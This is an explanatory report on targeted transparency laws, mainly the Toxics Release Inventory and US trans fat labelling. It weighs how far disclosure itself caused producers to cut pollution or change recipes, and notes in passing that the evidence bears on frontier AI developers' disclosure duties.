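# Disclosure laws that changed what producers do, and what they imply for frontier AI developers

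## What is a targeted transparency law, and how can it work without consumers?

A targeted transparency law requires firms or public agencies to publish specified facts in a set form, to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. For example, a factory must report how many pounds of each listed chemical it released in a year, a food maker must print the fat content on the packet, and a restaurant must hang its hygiene grade in the window. The law requires only publication, so the factory may go on releasing the chemical and its neighbours may ignore the figure. The discloser is the firm or agency that must publish, and a user is anyone who acts on the published facts. Users include investors, neighbours, journalists, regulators and competitors as well as consumers.

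The term "targeted transparency" comes from *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which compares eighteen such policies. American examples go back at least to the food law of 1906 and the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, but such policies became common much later. Fung, Graham and Weil counted 133 adopted by the US federal government alone from 1996 to 2005, as reported in The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*. Three American cases have a particular reputation for changing what producers do: the Toxics Release Inventory, which lists factories' chemical releases; the labelling of trans fat; and restaurant hygiene grades. In the usual account, most of the improvement came from firms that cleaned up or changed their recipes, and less from consumers who chose differently. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have similar duties,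 and the older laws are the main evidence about what such duties can achieve.

### How it differs from other rules

American governments have tried most of the alternatives for workplace safety in turn. Early factory laws, beginning with one in Massachusetts in 1886, set specific standards, such as shields on machinery, which inspectors enforced. Under workers' compensation insurance, which Maryland adopted first in 1902, employers paid premiums that depended partly on their injury record, so the premiums acted as a kind of tax on injuries. Then in 1983 the federal safety agency ordered employers to inform workers about the hazardous chemicals they handled, and left the workers to decide how to respond.

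A standard specifies what a firm must do, and a tax sets what it pays for not doing it. A disclosure law specifies only what the firm must publish, so the firm has to work out from other people's reactions whether its conduct is acceptable. Fung and colleagues describe these reactions as an ambiguous signal, and that ambiguity makes the results of disclosure harder to predict than those of a standard or a tax.

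Targeted transparency differs from two similar kinds of public information. A warning ("keep out of the reach of children") gives an instruction without the facts behind it. General openness laws, such as the US Freedom of Information Act, open government records to anyone who asks and aren't meant to inform any particular decision. Kwoka and Dupey point out in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation* that such laws don't make the government create any particular information. A targeted law often does require someone to produce a new number. It specifies who must disclose, what they must measure, and the format and frequency of their reports, and it needs penalties for late or false filing. Although it regulates the hazard itself only lightly, its reporting rules have to be strict.

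Disclosure suits some hazards badly because it leaves everyone free to do nothing in response. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise using another tool when no agreed measure exists, nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or the agency lacks the capacity to oversee reporting. They also prefer a ban when uneven responses would leave an unacceptable danger, and give mercury in food as an example.

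### The action cycle

The action cycle is the theory of how publishing information about a hazard reduces it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), the working paper behind the book, describes the cycle in six steps. For a label on biscuits, the steps are as follows.

1. A law requires biscuit makers to disclose saturated fat.
2. The figure appears on the packet.
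3. A shopper reads it and compares brands.
4. The shopper buys a different biscuit.
5. The first maker notices the lost sale and works out the reason.
6. It changes the recipe.

Any step in this chain can fail, and even if every step works, the law may not achieve its purpose. The 2004 paper therefore distinguishes policies that have effects, which change people's behaviour, from policies that are effective, which change it in ways that serve the law's purpose. For example, a label meant to prevent heart disease has an effect but is not effective if it leads shoppers to switch to biscuits with fewer calories and more saturated fat.

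The central claim of both works is that people use a new fact only when it fits the way they already make choices, because they have little time and settle for decisions that are good enough. Both works call such a fact "embedded". Whether a fact becomes embedded depends on three things: whether it is valuable to the user, whether it arrives at the right time and place in a usable format, and whether the user can understand it. A letter grade on a restaurant door does well on all three. A home buyer would need figures on toxic releases while looking at houses, but they are in a database that lists pounds of chemicals plant by plant. Fung and colleagues rate the toxics data "low" for embeddedness.

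Users' reactions must also become embedded in the firm's own decisions. Managers respond when a reaction affects something they care about (profit, market share, reputation) and they can detect it and interpret it correctly. A cereal company may blame a rival's advertising for a fall in sales when the real cause is the sugar figure on its own box. Even a car maker that understands why buyers have begun to avoid a model may need three or four years to redesign it. The 2004 paper treats this double embedding, in users' decisions and then in the firm's, as the most important condition for success, provided the information is accurate.

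Of the eight American policies that the book examines closely, only corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades score high on both sides, and the authors judge both highly effective. This fits the claim well, but they built the theory from the same cases, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new cases would be. The 2004 paper also rates mortgage-lending disclosure as highly effective, and ordinary customers play little part in that case.

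### Cycles with little consumer choice

Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their mortgage lending, and the data now cover the race, gender, income and neighbourhood of borrowers. Few people consult these data when they choose a lender, but advocacy groups used them to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate for more loans to neglected areas. Regulators used them too, because under a separate law they weigh a bank's record of lending to its community before they approve a merger. According to Fung and colleagues, bank executives pay little attention to this record day to day but a great deal when a merger is pending. All six steps of the cycle take place here, with a campaigner or an official rather than a consumer as the user at steps 3 and 4.

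Firms can also act before any user does. Fung and colleagues (2004) recount that American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic releases nearly a year before the first figures came out. Food companies launched healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory, and Weil and colleagues cite research that found water suppliers also acted early. In these cases, managers acted on a forecast of steps 3 and 4. Fung and colleagues liken this to deterrence under ordinary regulation, where firms comply to avoid a penalty.

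Early action of this kind is only suggestive evidence. Firms may not keep their promises to make reductions, and a food company that introduced a low-fat line ahead of the law may have been following a fashion. Anticipation also makes it harder to tell whether a law worked "without consumers". If a firm changes its recipe because it expects to lose customers, and they stay because of the change, its sales will stay flat even though fear of losing them drove the change. Flat sales therefore can't show whether a firm was worried about customers or only about a newspaper headline.

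A disclosure law can also work more directly, without anyone outside the company using the information. Some chief executives said that having to sign their companies' toxic release reports made them focus on the total for the first time.

### Producer response and consumer switching

Even if motives are unknown, we can calculate where a reduction took place. If each product in a market contains some amount of a hazard, such as grams of a harmful fat per serving, the market average is the sum of each product's hazard multiplied by its share of sales. That average can fall because firms make their products safer (the producer response) or because buyers move to products that were already safer (consumer switching). In food, producers mainly respond through reformulation, a change in ingredients or recipe.

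The formula that separates them is:

change in average hazard = Σ (average share × change in hazard) + Σ (average hazard × change in share)

Σ means "add up over all products", and each "average" is the midpoint between a product's values before and after. The first sum is the producer response and the second is consumer switching. Together they equal the whole change exactly, with nothing left over. Here is an invented market with two brands:

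| | Hazard | Market share | Producer response | Consumer switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 4 g → 1 g | 50% → 40% | 0.45 × (−3) = −1.35 g | 2.5 × (−0.10) = −0.25 g |
| Brand B | 2 g → 2 g | 50% → 60% | 0.55 × 0 = 0 g | 2 × 0.10 = +0.20 g |
| Whole market | 3.0 g → 1.6 g | 100% | −1.35 g | −0.05 g |

The average falls by 1.40 g. Brand A's new recipe accounts for 1.35 g of that, and the tenth of the market that changed brands accounts for only 0.05 g.

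*Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (Gressier, Sassi and Frost, 2021) multiplies each change in recipe by the product's share in the first year instead of using midpoints, and counts the interaction between changing recipes and changing shares as switching. For the two brands above, this method gives a producer response of −1.50 g and switching of +0.10 g. By this method, switching seems to have made matters slightly worse, because the customers who left brand A were leaving what had become the cleaner product. The sign of a small switching term may therefore depend on the method, but the producer term is large under both methods.

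Products also enter and leave the market, and a new product has no earlier version to compare it with. Gressier and colleagues count these changes separately as product renewal. They studied the sodium content of what people in the United Kingdom ate and drank between 2008/09 and 2016/17, during a salt reduction campaign. The average fell by 16.1 mg per 100 g. Reformulation contributed 12.0 mg of that fall, renewal 2.5 mg and switching 1.6 mg. When they left out drinks, switching raised the average by 3.2 mg.

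*Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2024), a later study, found a larger role for buyers of drinks. Reformulation cut the sugar density of their purchases by 19 percent, renewal by 14 percent and switching by 8 percent. The salt programme combined public education with targets for manufacturers, and the sugar programme combined a tax on sugary drinks with voluntary targets for food. The studies show that producers' effects can be separated from consumers' using real data, and that producers can account for most of a fall. Neither programme was a disclosure law, however, so what a label alone would do remains an open question.

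The split also doesn't show what caused the changes. Brand A may have changed its recipe because it was losing customers, in which case switching caused the producer response even though the switching term is only 0.05 g. It may equally have feared a lawsuit or found a cheaper fat.

### Telling the law's effect from everything else

The average can fall after a law takes effect for reasons other than the law. Researchers usually separate the law's effect from other causes with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place subject to the law with the change over the same period in a place without it. Suppose that cases of an illness fall from 200 to 150 a year in a state that adopts a disclosure law, and from 180 to 160 in a neighbouring state that does not. Cases fell by 50 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the estimated effect of the law is the difference, 30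 fewer cases a year.

This comparison assumes that, without the law, the first state would also have improved by 20. That assumption is especially hard to defend for disclosure laws, because legislators often pass them after a scare. If the 200 cases came from one unusually bad year, the number would probably have fallen even without the law. A national law leaves no unaffected state to compare against, so researchers have to use other countries or exempt firms instead.

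A placebo test checks this reasoning. The researcher repeats the calculation where the law cannot have had an effect, for instance by pretending that it began three years earlier, or by counting broken legs instead of food poisoning. The result should be close to zero. If the calculation shows an "effect" on broken legs, the two states were diverging for some other reason and the original result is in doubt. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test would not detect another cause that arose in the same year and affected only food poisoning.

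Both techniques need figures from before the law, but some disclosure laws produce the first figures anyone has. Difference-in-differences takes four numbers, before and after in each of two places. A law that starts the measuring supplies only one of them, the "after" for the firms it covers. The Toxics Release Inventory is the standard example. Fung and colleagues note that companies had to set up systems to track and add up their releases, often for the first time. The first report therefore describes factories that already knew publication was coming. If they had begun to cut releases in anticipation, the decline from that first year understates the law's effect. If releases were already falling for other reasons, the decline overstates it. The inventory's data can't show which happened. The early inventory also lacked a comparison group, because the power plants and mines it exempted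 filed no reports.

The problem is much milder where someone else was already measuring the hazard. Health inspectors score kitchens and file the results whether or not restaurants post a grade, and a laboratory can test a food for fat that its label doesn't mention. The problem is worst when only the discloser can measure the hazard, which is also when the case for requiring disclosure is strongest.

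## Did the Toxics Release Inventory make factories pollute less?

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It reached more than 500,000 people, and the official count of immediate deaths was 2,259, according to *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a guide for American plants by the consultancy ALL4. The next year, more than 150 people needed medical attention after a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia. Managers there had not told the local authorities, because they did not expect the gas to leave the site. In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act.

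Much of the Act prepares towns for accidents like the one in Bhopal. Section 313, which created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), instead covers the chemicals that a plant releases over a whole year, most of them during normal operations. Congress wanted the reports to inform the public and to help government agencies develop regulations and standards. Because agencies could also act on the figures, it is harder to tell what publication achieved by itself.

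### What a plant must report

The original rules, in the U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* (2011), apply to manufacturing plants with ten or more full-time employees. Such a plant must report on every listed chemical it handles above a threshold. The threshold is 10,000 pounds a year for a chemical the plant only uses, such as a solvent for cleaning parts, and 25,000 pounds for one it makes or processes. (The second threshold was 75,000 pounds for 1987 and 50,000 for 1988.) Both thresholds count the amount handled, whether or not any of it escapes, so a plant that uses 12,000 pounds of solvent and recaptures all of it must still report.

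The plant files a separate form for each chemical with its state and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by 1 July of the following year. The form gives the amount that entered the air, water and land, the largest amount on site at any one time (as a range), and how the plant treats each waste stream and how well the treatment works. A senior manager certifies that the form is accurate and complete. The plant may use data it already collects, or reasonable estimates where it has none, and the law does not require it to measure anything new. Since 1990, plants have also had to report how much they recycle and what they do to create less waste.

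The 1986 law required EPA to put all this in a computer database that anyone could consult. According to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, preliminary figures for each plant now come out in mid-July, the complete data in October and EPA's own analysis the following January. The analysis can run late, and EPA didn't issue the one for 2023 until August 2025.

The inventory has grown since 1987. Federal facilities joined in 1994, EPA added 243 chemicals in 1995, and mines and power stations began to report in 1998. These additions raise the reported total even if no plant changes its releases, so a fair trend has to use only the chemicals and industries covered throughout. EPA has repeatedly moved the starting year for the same reason. Its *1997 TRI Public Data Release* (2022) made most of its comparisons with 1995, while earlier editions used 1988 and 1991.

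The latest additions are PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. A 2019 defence law adds a PFAS to the list automatically after certain official steps, such as EPA finalising a toxicity value for it. According to EPA's *Addition of Certain PFAS to the TRI*, the list for 2025 included 205 PFAS, and a February 2026 rule confirmed one more for 2026, with first reports due by July 2027. The reporting threshold is only 100 pounds, but few plants reported on PFAS, and from the 2024 reports onwards EPA withdrew an exemption that had let plants ignore them in low concentrations. In October 2024 EPA also proposed adding 16 more PFAS and 15 categories, which would cover over 100 further substances.

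### How far reported releases fell

The inventory's reputation comes from its early years. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, according to Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005). Analysts usually start from 1988 because they distrust the first year's reports. Releases fell by more than half in 22 states and rose in only three states and the District of Columbia. In 1996 EPA told the Clinton administration that the programme was widely regarded as one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools.

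The decline continued after the inventory expanded. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases fell 54 percent from 1998 to 2023, while the economy grew 74 percent. This figure can't simply be added to the earlier 45 percent, because it covers more industries and chemicals.

The total has risen recently. Borst (2025), in the news report *EPA*, gives 3.05 billion pounds for 2021, 3.28 billion for 2022 and 3.35 billion for 2023, a rise of about 10 percent in two years. At least some of that rise came from a rule change that required many natural gas processing plants to report for the first time in 2022. EPA's *TRI National Analysis* (2024) attributes that year's increase, which it puts at only 1 percent, to those plants.

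EPA finds that releases fell 21 percent between 2014 and 2023, excluding the gas plants. Releases to air fell by 245 million pounds. Electric utilities cut their air releases by 138 million pounds, equal to more than half that amount. Only power stations that burn coal or oil have to report, so if a gas-fired station replaces one of them, the old station's releases leave the inventory and the new station's are not added. About two thirds of the remaining releases are waste that plants put on land, largely at metal mines. The recent trend therefore depends heavily on how the country generates electricity and how much ore it mines, which makes it poor evidence for or against an effect of disclosure.

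As of January 2026, EPA's latest *TRI National Analysis* covered 2023. EPA (2025) had released preliminary 2024 figures from more than 21,000 plants, without an analysis of the trend.

### The refinery study

Bui, an economist at Brandeis University, had no figures from before 1987 for comparison, so she studied one industry closely enough to check other explanations for the fall. She chose oil refineries because there are few of them, engineers understand their technology well, and they reported some of the largest cuts. Other factories can improve their figures by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one, but refineries have little scope for this because crude oil makes up more than 90 percent of what they buy. She matched their toxic release reports with confidential census records of what each refinery bought, made and spent on pollution control, mostly for 1987 to 1995.

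Refineries' reported toxic releases to air fell by about 40 percent, or 42 million pounds, between 1988 and 1995. Releases to water rose by 54 percent, but that was less than 3 million pounds. Lower production can't explain the fall in air releases, since American refineries produced 9 percent more in 1995 than in 1987. A change of products can't explain it either, because the industry shifted towards petrol and jet fuel, and refineries that made more of these tended to release more toxics.

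She also tracked purchases of benzol, toluene, xylene and sulphuric acid, chemicals that together made up a fifth to a quarter of refineries' toxic releases. Between 1987 and 1992 the average refinery used more of these chemicals and released less of them, so it wasted a smaller share of what it bought. None of these checks could detect a refinery that had merely lowered its estimates, but they are otherwise good evidence that refineries became cleaner.

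The reason they did so is harder to establish. Bui found no reliable reaction in oil companies' share prices and turned to regulation, particularly rules unrelated to the inventory. The federal government sets standards for a few common air pollutants, including sulphur dioxide, soot and the vapours that form smog, and Congress strengthened many of these rules in 1990. Some pollutants fall into both groups. Benzene vapour, for example, counts as both a listed toxic and a smog-forming vapour, so when a refinery seals a tank to meet the smog rules, its reported toxic emissions fall too.

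Comparing counties is one way to test for this. A plant in a county that fails the federal air standards faces stricter rules, which often specify the equipment it must install. A county's status depends on common pollutants, not toxics, so the comparison is fairly reliable. After adjustment for starting levels, refineries in the failing counties released 2.6 fewer pounds of toxics a year per barrel of daily capacity than refineries elsewhere, a gap of about 30 percent of the 8.7-pound average. Refineries that spent more on running their ordinary air-pollution equipment also released modestly less toxic pollution to air. A large increase in spending (one standard deviation) went with a fall of roughly 3 to 8 percent.

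Bui concludes that disclosure may have contributed to the fall but did not cause it alone. She also concludes that there is strong evidence the clean-up was a by-product of ordinary regulation, but her results do not quite establish that most of it was.

They show that ordinary regulation reduced toxic releases, but not by how much over time, because the county comparison measures differences between places and the 40 percent fall happened between years. The spending effect is too small to explain that fall unless spending rose enormously. She also had to assume that refineries did not buy ordinary pollution equipment to improve their toxic figures. If some did, part of the apparent effect of regulation was a response to disclosure.

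State laws are another possible explanation. By 2004 about 35 states had added their own laws to the federal inventory. Refineries in states that only required extra reports or offered help were no cleaner than those in states that did nothing. But refineries released 10 to 14 pounds less per barrel of daily capacity in states that set a numerical goal for cutting toxic releases, once the goal was in force. Bui infers that disclosure worked mainly through state officials, who saw the figures and acted on them.

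The size of that estimate is a reason for caution. She calculates that 10 pounds would be an 86 percent cut for an average refinery in a state with no programme, so 14 pounds is more than such a refinery releases. Refineries in states with goals also started out much dirtier, at 53 pounds compared with 32 in states with no programme. She adjusts for the starting level, but very dirty plants can often still cut pollution cheaply, and an unusually high first report tends to be followed by a lower one whatever the state does. The goals were also weak, since she notes in a later paper that no state attached penalties to them.

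### State programmes and voluntary targets

The later paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2010), looks beyond refineries to 7,157 manufacturing plants from 1988 to 2003, and counts only chemicals whose reporting rules stayed the same. It studies pollution prevention programmes, through which governments encourage plants to create less waste in the first place. States adopted 38 of these programmes at different times, 27 of them before 1990, so plants in states that had not yet adopted one can serve as a comparison.

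Average releases were 39 percent lower after a state adopted a programme than before, but Bui attributes only about 12 percent to the programmes themselves. The estimate is 24 percent for states that adopted programmes early and 5 percent for those that adopted them late. Free technical advice and educational outreach worked best. Filing fees were associated with higher reported releases, which may reflect a change in reporting rather than in pollution.

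Her estimate for the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 is much larger, a cut of 65 to 76 percent, but it is much less convincing because the Act applied everywhere at once. She compares 1988 and 1989 with the years that followed, which doesn't separate the Act's effect from the effects of other nationwide changes from 1990 onward, including stricter air-pollution rules and growing public attention to the inventory itself.

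Some states, including Massachusetts and New Jersey, also require plants to draw up plans for using or releasing fewer toxics. Bui sorts state programmes into six types (advice, outreach, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting), but planning requirements are not among them. If planning laws made a difference, she may have attributed it to whatever else those states were doing.

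EPA's 33/50 programme is the best-known voluntary effort. EPA invited more than 5,000 companies to cut their releases of 17 priority chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, and releases fell past the final target a year early. The programme began in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so cuts that companies had already made counted towards its success. Nearly all of the 17 chemicals were also regulated under the Clean Air Act. In the sample of 7,157 plants, the 17 chemicals made up 21 percent of releases, but the ones outside the Act made up only 0.04 percent, so there is almost no data for separating the voluntary programme's effect from that of the compulsory one.

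The cause is much clearer for one small group of chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, the international treaty on the ozone layer, required countries to phase out chlorofluorocarbons during the 1990s. These and related substances made up under 2 percent of the sample's releases. The inventory records their decline like any other, though a ban was already removing them from use.

### The chemicals added in 1995

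In 1995, EPA added 243 chemicals to the inventory's list of 363, which required plants to publish figures they had never had to disclose. Because the plants did not choose the timing, the expansion is the closest thing to an experiment that the inventory offers. The draft *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2011) followed reports on the new chemicals from 38,086 plants between 1995 and 2000.

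The study also lacks the comparison group an experiment needs, because every plant in it had to disclose. The inventory has no 1994 figures for the new chemicals, so the expansion repeats the missing-baseline problem of 1987. Comparing the new chemicals with those already on the list might have shown whether releases of the new ones fell faster, but the draft examines only the new ones. It can show which kinds of plant did better than others, but not whether disclosure made plants in general do better.

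The reported amounts rose over six years. On the draft's logarithmic scale, they rose by 0.42 at plants in the same city as their company's headquarters and by 0.68 at other plants. The increase was 0.40 at privately owned plants and 0.75 at those owned by publicly listed companies. The plants that "improved most" were therefore those whose figures rose least. The rise does not prove that plants polluted more, because the measure includes waste and transfers as well as releases, and some plants may have begun to report a chemical only when their use of it crossed the threshold.

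The published version, *How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2013), again finds particularly rapid improvement at plants near headquarters, and also at plants with sister plants nearby. Large plants improved more slowly than small ones in sparsely industrial regions and at a similar pace in densely industrial ones. The draft gave contradictory accounts of plant size, so the published result is the one to use.

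Doshi and colleagues suggest two reasons why being near headquarters might matter. Senior managers live in the same community as the plant and would find a bad figure embarrassing, and they can more easily send people who know how to fix the problem. The data do not distinguish between these reasons. They also don't rule out the possibility that companies run the plants near their head office better in general, and would have handled the new chemicals better there even if the figures had stayed private.

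### Which neighbourhoods benefited

A national total can fall by half while releases in a particular district rise. Doshi and colleagues cite earlier research that found pollution varied with local socio-economic conditions, and that plants faced stronger pressure where voting and environmental activism were more common. If pressure from neighbours drove the cuts, poorer districts with less political influence probably gained less. But higher pollution in those districts would not show that they did, because a plant can start and end dirtier than average and still cut its releases at the same rate as other plants.

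The headquarters result does concern change over time. People who lived near a branch plant far from its head office fared worse than people whose local plant was in the same city as its head office, and the draft finds the same gap when it weights air emissions by toxicity. But headquarters cities also have poor districts, and neither Bui nor Doshi and colleagues compared plants by their neighbours' income, so their evidence doesn't show whether poorer neighbourhoods got an equal share of the improvement.

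### How much of the fall disclosure caused

Disclosure probably caused part of the fall in toxic releases, but not all of it. Manufacturers promised cuts before the first figures came out, and the 33/50 program took its baseline from the inventory. But ordinary air-pollution rules also reduced toxic releases as a by-product, state advisers helped plants waste less, and a treaty removed some chemicals from use. Bui doubts that anyone will ever have definitive evidence, and neither of her studies estimates disclosure's share.

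Any such number would depend on what the inventory is compared with. If no plant had added up its releases, officials would have had little basis for setting a target, and executives would have had no total to be alarmed by. If plants had sent the same reports to EPA in confidence, both would still have had the figures, but without pressure from outsiders. Publication alone therefore probably had a smaller effect than the inventory as a whole, but none of these studies separates the two.

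At most, the evidence supports the claim that the inventory contributed, alongside other regulation, to a fall in releases that was real at least at refineries. The size of its contribution is unknown. Claiming that publishing the figures cut toxic releases by nearly half credits the law with the entire fall that followed it.

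## Why did food makers remove trans fat once it had to be labelled?

The evidence on trans fat is better than the evidence on toxic releases, because laboratories could measure the fat in food and in people's blood without relying on makers' labels. Artificial trans fat forms when manufacturers partially hydrogenate vegetable oil to make it semi-solid. *New Food Choices Free of Trans Fats Better Align U.S. Diets* (Rahkovsky, Martinez and Kuchler, 2012) explains that this fat was cheaper than the alternatives and gave food a longer shelf life. Makers put it in margarine, snacks and desserts, and restaurants fried with it. Beef and dairy products contain small amounts of natural trans fat, which changing the oil doesn't remove.

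Trans fat use grew from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because health advice had steered the industry away from animal fats and tropical oils. In 1990, researchers reported an experiment in which 59 healthy adults ate three diets that differed mainly in the type of fat, each for three weeks. According to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*, the trans fat diet raised LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries, and lowered HDL cholesterol, which is thought to protect them, compared with a diet high in oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil.

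### What the rule required

In 1994 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to add trans fat to the nutrition panel on packaged foods. The agency proposed a rule in 1999 and issued the final version in July 2003. From 1 January 2006, FDA's *Food Labeling* (2003) required makers to print the grams of trans fat per serving on a separate line below saturated fat. Amounts under half a gram counted as zero. The panel gave no recommended daily limit, so shoppers could judge the amount only by comparing products. Restaurants did not have to disclose anything unless they made a nutrition claim.

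CSPI had wanted a single figure for trans and saturated fat combined, but the food industry preferred separate figures. In LSE's *Ask Not What Product Labeling Can Do For You*, the sociologist David Schleifer describes the letters that companies sent to the FDA about the 1999 proposal. The snack maker Frito-Lay was already working with sunflower growers on a replacement oil, and Monsanto was developing new soybeans. Both would gain more from these investments if labels showed zero trans fat on a separate line. The FDA also stated in the final rule that it wanted to prompt companies to change their recipes.

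### What the FDA predicted

Americans were getting about 2 percent of their calories from artificial trans fat. The FDA predicted that the label would lower this by 0.0378 percentage points, or roughly a fiftieth. Most of the reduction, 0.0359 points, would come from margarine makers removing a tenth of the trans fat in their products. The remaining 0.0019 points would come from shoppers choosing differently.

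The nineteen-to-one ratio between the forecast effects of producers and consumers means very little. The FDA deliberately chose low figures to avoid overstating the benefits. Its review of earlier research suggested that people who read the label would lower total trans fat intake by between 0.5 and 5.5 percent, but it used only 0.1 percent. At the top of that range, consumer choice would have removed about 0.106 points, three times as much as the margarine makers. The FDA also left out baked goods, although they supplied more trans fat than margarine did, because companies disagreed about whether bakers could find a workable substitute. In its 1999 proposal, the agency had assumed that every margarine would change and forecast a fall at least eleven times larger.

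The FDA expected margarine makers to change their recipes, partly because many people bought margarine thinking it was healthier than butter. A bad figure on the label would therefore hurt margarine sales more than doughnut sales. The agency also expected consumer groups to focus on the brands that still contained trans fat as others removed it. It knew, too, that margarine makers in several European countries had removed trans fat altogether once the public became concerned.

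Even the small predicted change seemed worthwhile. Van Camp, Hooker and Lin (2012) report in *Changes in fat contents of US snack foods* that the FDA expected the label to prevent 240 to 480 deaths a year after three years. The agency estimated that testing, new labels and new recipes would cost the industry $139 million to $275 million.

### How far recipes changed

The best-known product study appeared as a letter in the New England Journal of Medicine in May 2010. According to Baking Business' *Trans fat reductions exceed saturated fat gains*, Dariush Mozaffarian of Harvard and two CSPI researchers examined 83 brand-name foods, 58 from supermarkets and 25 from restaurants, before and after their makers changed the recipes. Average trans fat fell by 92 percent.

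The study covered only foods that their makers had already reformulated to reduce trans fat. The 92 percent figure therefore shows how thoroughly companies changed those recipes, but not how many companies chose to reformulate. CSPI also had a stake in the result because it was pressing for government restrictions on trans fat (Associated Press, 2010).

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013), included the foods that did not change. In 2007, CSPI staff searched the shelves of three large supermarket chains and listed 360 products with at least half a gram of trans fat per serving. Of these, 270 were still on sale in 2011. Makers had reduced the trans fat in 178 of them, and the average across all 270 had fallen by 49 percent, from 1.9 g to 0.9 g.

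Most of that fall came early. The average dropped by 30 percent from 2007 to 2008, by 12 percent over the next two years and by 3 percent from 2010 to 2011. The products that still had at least half a gram of trans fat in 2011 averaged 1.9 g, the same as the whole group in 2007. Makers evidently tended either to remove most of the trans fat or to leave the recipe alone.

Companies responded very differently to the same law. Average trans fat in Kellogg's products on the list fell from 2.3 g to 0.3 g and in General Mills' from 1.9 g to 1.4 g, while the supermarket chain Giant's own-brand products stayed at 2.4 g. Part of the difference may come from what each company sells. Trans fat fell by more than 80 percent in doughnuts and frozen potatoes but by only 19 percent in popcorn and margarine.

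The survey began a year after the label became compulsory, so it left out every product that had already changed. The 11 margarines in the survey, for example, came from companies that were still using trans fat in 2007. The 49 percent fall therefore covers only companies that were slower to change, and probably understates the total change since 2003.

Some food makers began reducing trans fat before the labelling deadline of January 2006. *Trans-Border Reformulation* (Hooker and Downs, 2014) cites earlier research which found that partially hydrogenated oil was the main oil in 42 percent of cookies sold in the United States in 2001–02 and in 15 percent by 2005–06. According to *Friend or PHO*, the cracker maker Nabisco also changed some of its products before the deadline and advertised them as free of trans fat.

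Schleifer goes further and writes that trans fat was mostly gone by the time packets began to list it. He bases this on a trade association's count of at least 10,000 reformulated products by 2009, but 2009 was three years after the labelling deadline. The 360 products on supermarket shelves in 2007 also suggest that he overstates how much had changed by then.

### Whether shoppers switched

None of these studies separates producer response from consumer switching, because that requires sales figures for each product as well as recipes. The closest evidence comes from margarine. *The impact of mandatory trans fat labeling on product mix* (Wang, Wei and Caswell, 2016) tracked both the products on sale and what people bought for over a decade. Margarines and spreads with a "trans fat free" claim rose from 1.2 percent of spending in 2001 to 5.9 percent in 2007, then fell to 1.8 percent in 2011.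 Many of the products that makers launched after the rule left the market within five years.

These figures cover only products that advertised the claim, so they leave out shoppers who chose a margarine by reading the panel on the back. Still, the advertised products never attracted more than a small share of the market and soon lost most of what they had gained.

Rahkovsky and colleagues, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, studied new foods of all kinds from 2006 to 2010. They counted a product as successful if at least 1 percent of the shops in their sample stocked it. Products with trans fat succeeded about as often as products without it, which is evidence against the idea that consumers in general were rejecting trans fat. Among the products without it, those that said so on the front of the packet did better than those that did not. But companies may have put the claim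 on products they already expected to sell.

Shoppers therefore seem to have switched rather little, though makers may still have changed their recipes for fear that they would.

### What makers used instead

Removing trans fat improves a food less if saturated fat replaces it. Van Camp and colleagues checked for this substitution in the labels of more than 5,000 chips and cookies launched in the United States between 2001 and 2009. The share containing partially hydrogenated oil fell by 45 percentage points among chips and 42 points among cookies. Chip makers moved largely to sunflower and other unsaturated oils, and saturated fat content did not change consistently.

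Cookies need a firmer fat, and many bakers turned to palm oil, which is high in saturated fat. Palm oil was in 15 percent of new cookies in 2001 and 56 percent in 2009. Over the same period, average saturated fat in new cookies rose by about half a gram per 30 g serving. From 2006, when labels began to list both trans and saturated fat, to 2009, the combined amount fell only slightly, from 2.95 g to 2.87 g per serving.

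Other studies seem more favourable. Trans and saturated fat combined fell in 52 of the 58 reformulated supermarket products and 24 of the 25 reformulated restaurant products, according to Nutrition Insight's *Most companies replace trans fat with healthier fats, study finds*. But the average combined fall in the supermarket foods was 1.2 g per serving, and Otite and colleagues put the fall in trans fat alone at 1.8 g. If both averages cover the same foods, saturated fat replaced about a third of the trans fat. In the restaurant foods, the combined fall was larger than the fall in trans fat, so saturated fat also fell.

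Rahkovsky and colleagues found that new products without trans fat tended to have less saturated fat, less salt and fewer calories than new products with it, and concluded that companies generally chose healthier substitutes. This is weak evidence about substitution because many foods without trans fat never had any, so their low saturated fat doesn't show what bakers used in place of hydrogenated oil. Van Camp and colleagues also compared different products in different years, but their comparison is somewhat more informative because they compared cookies with other cookies.

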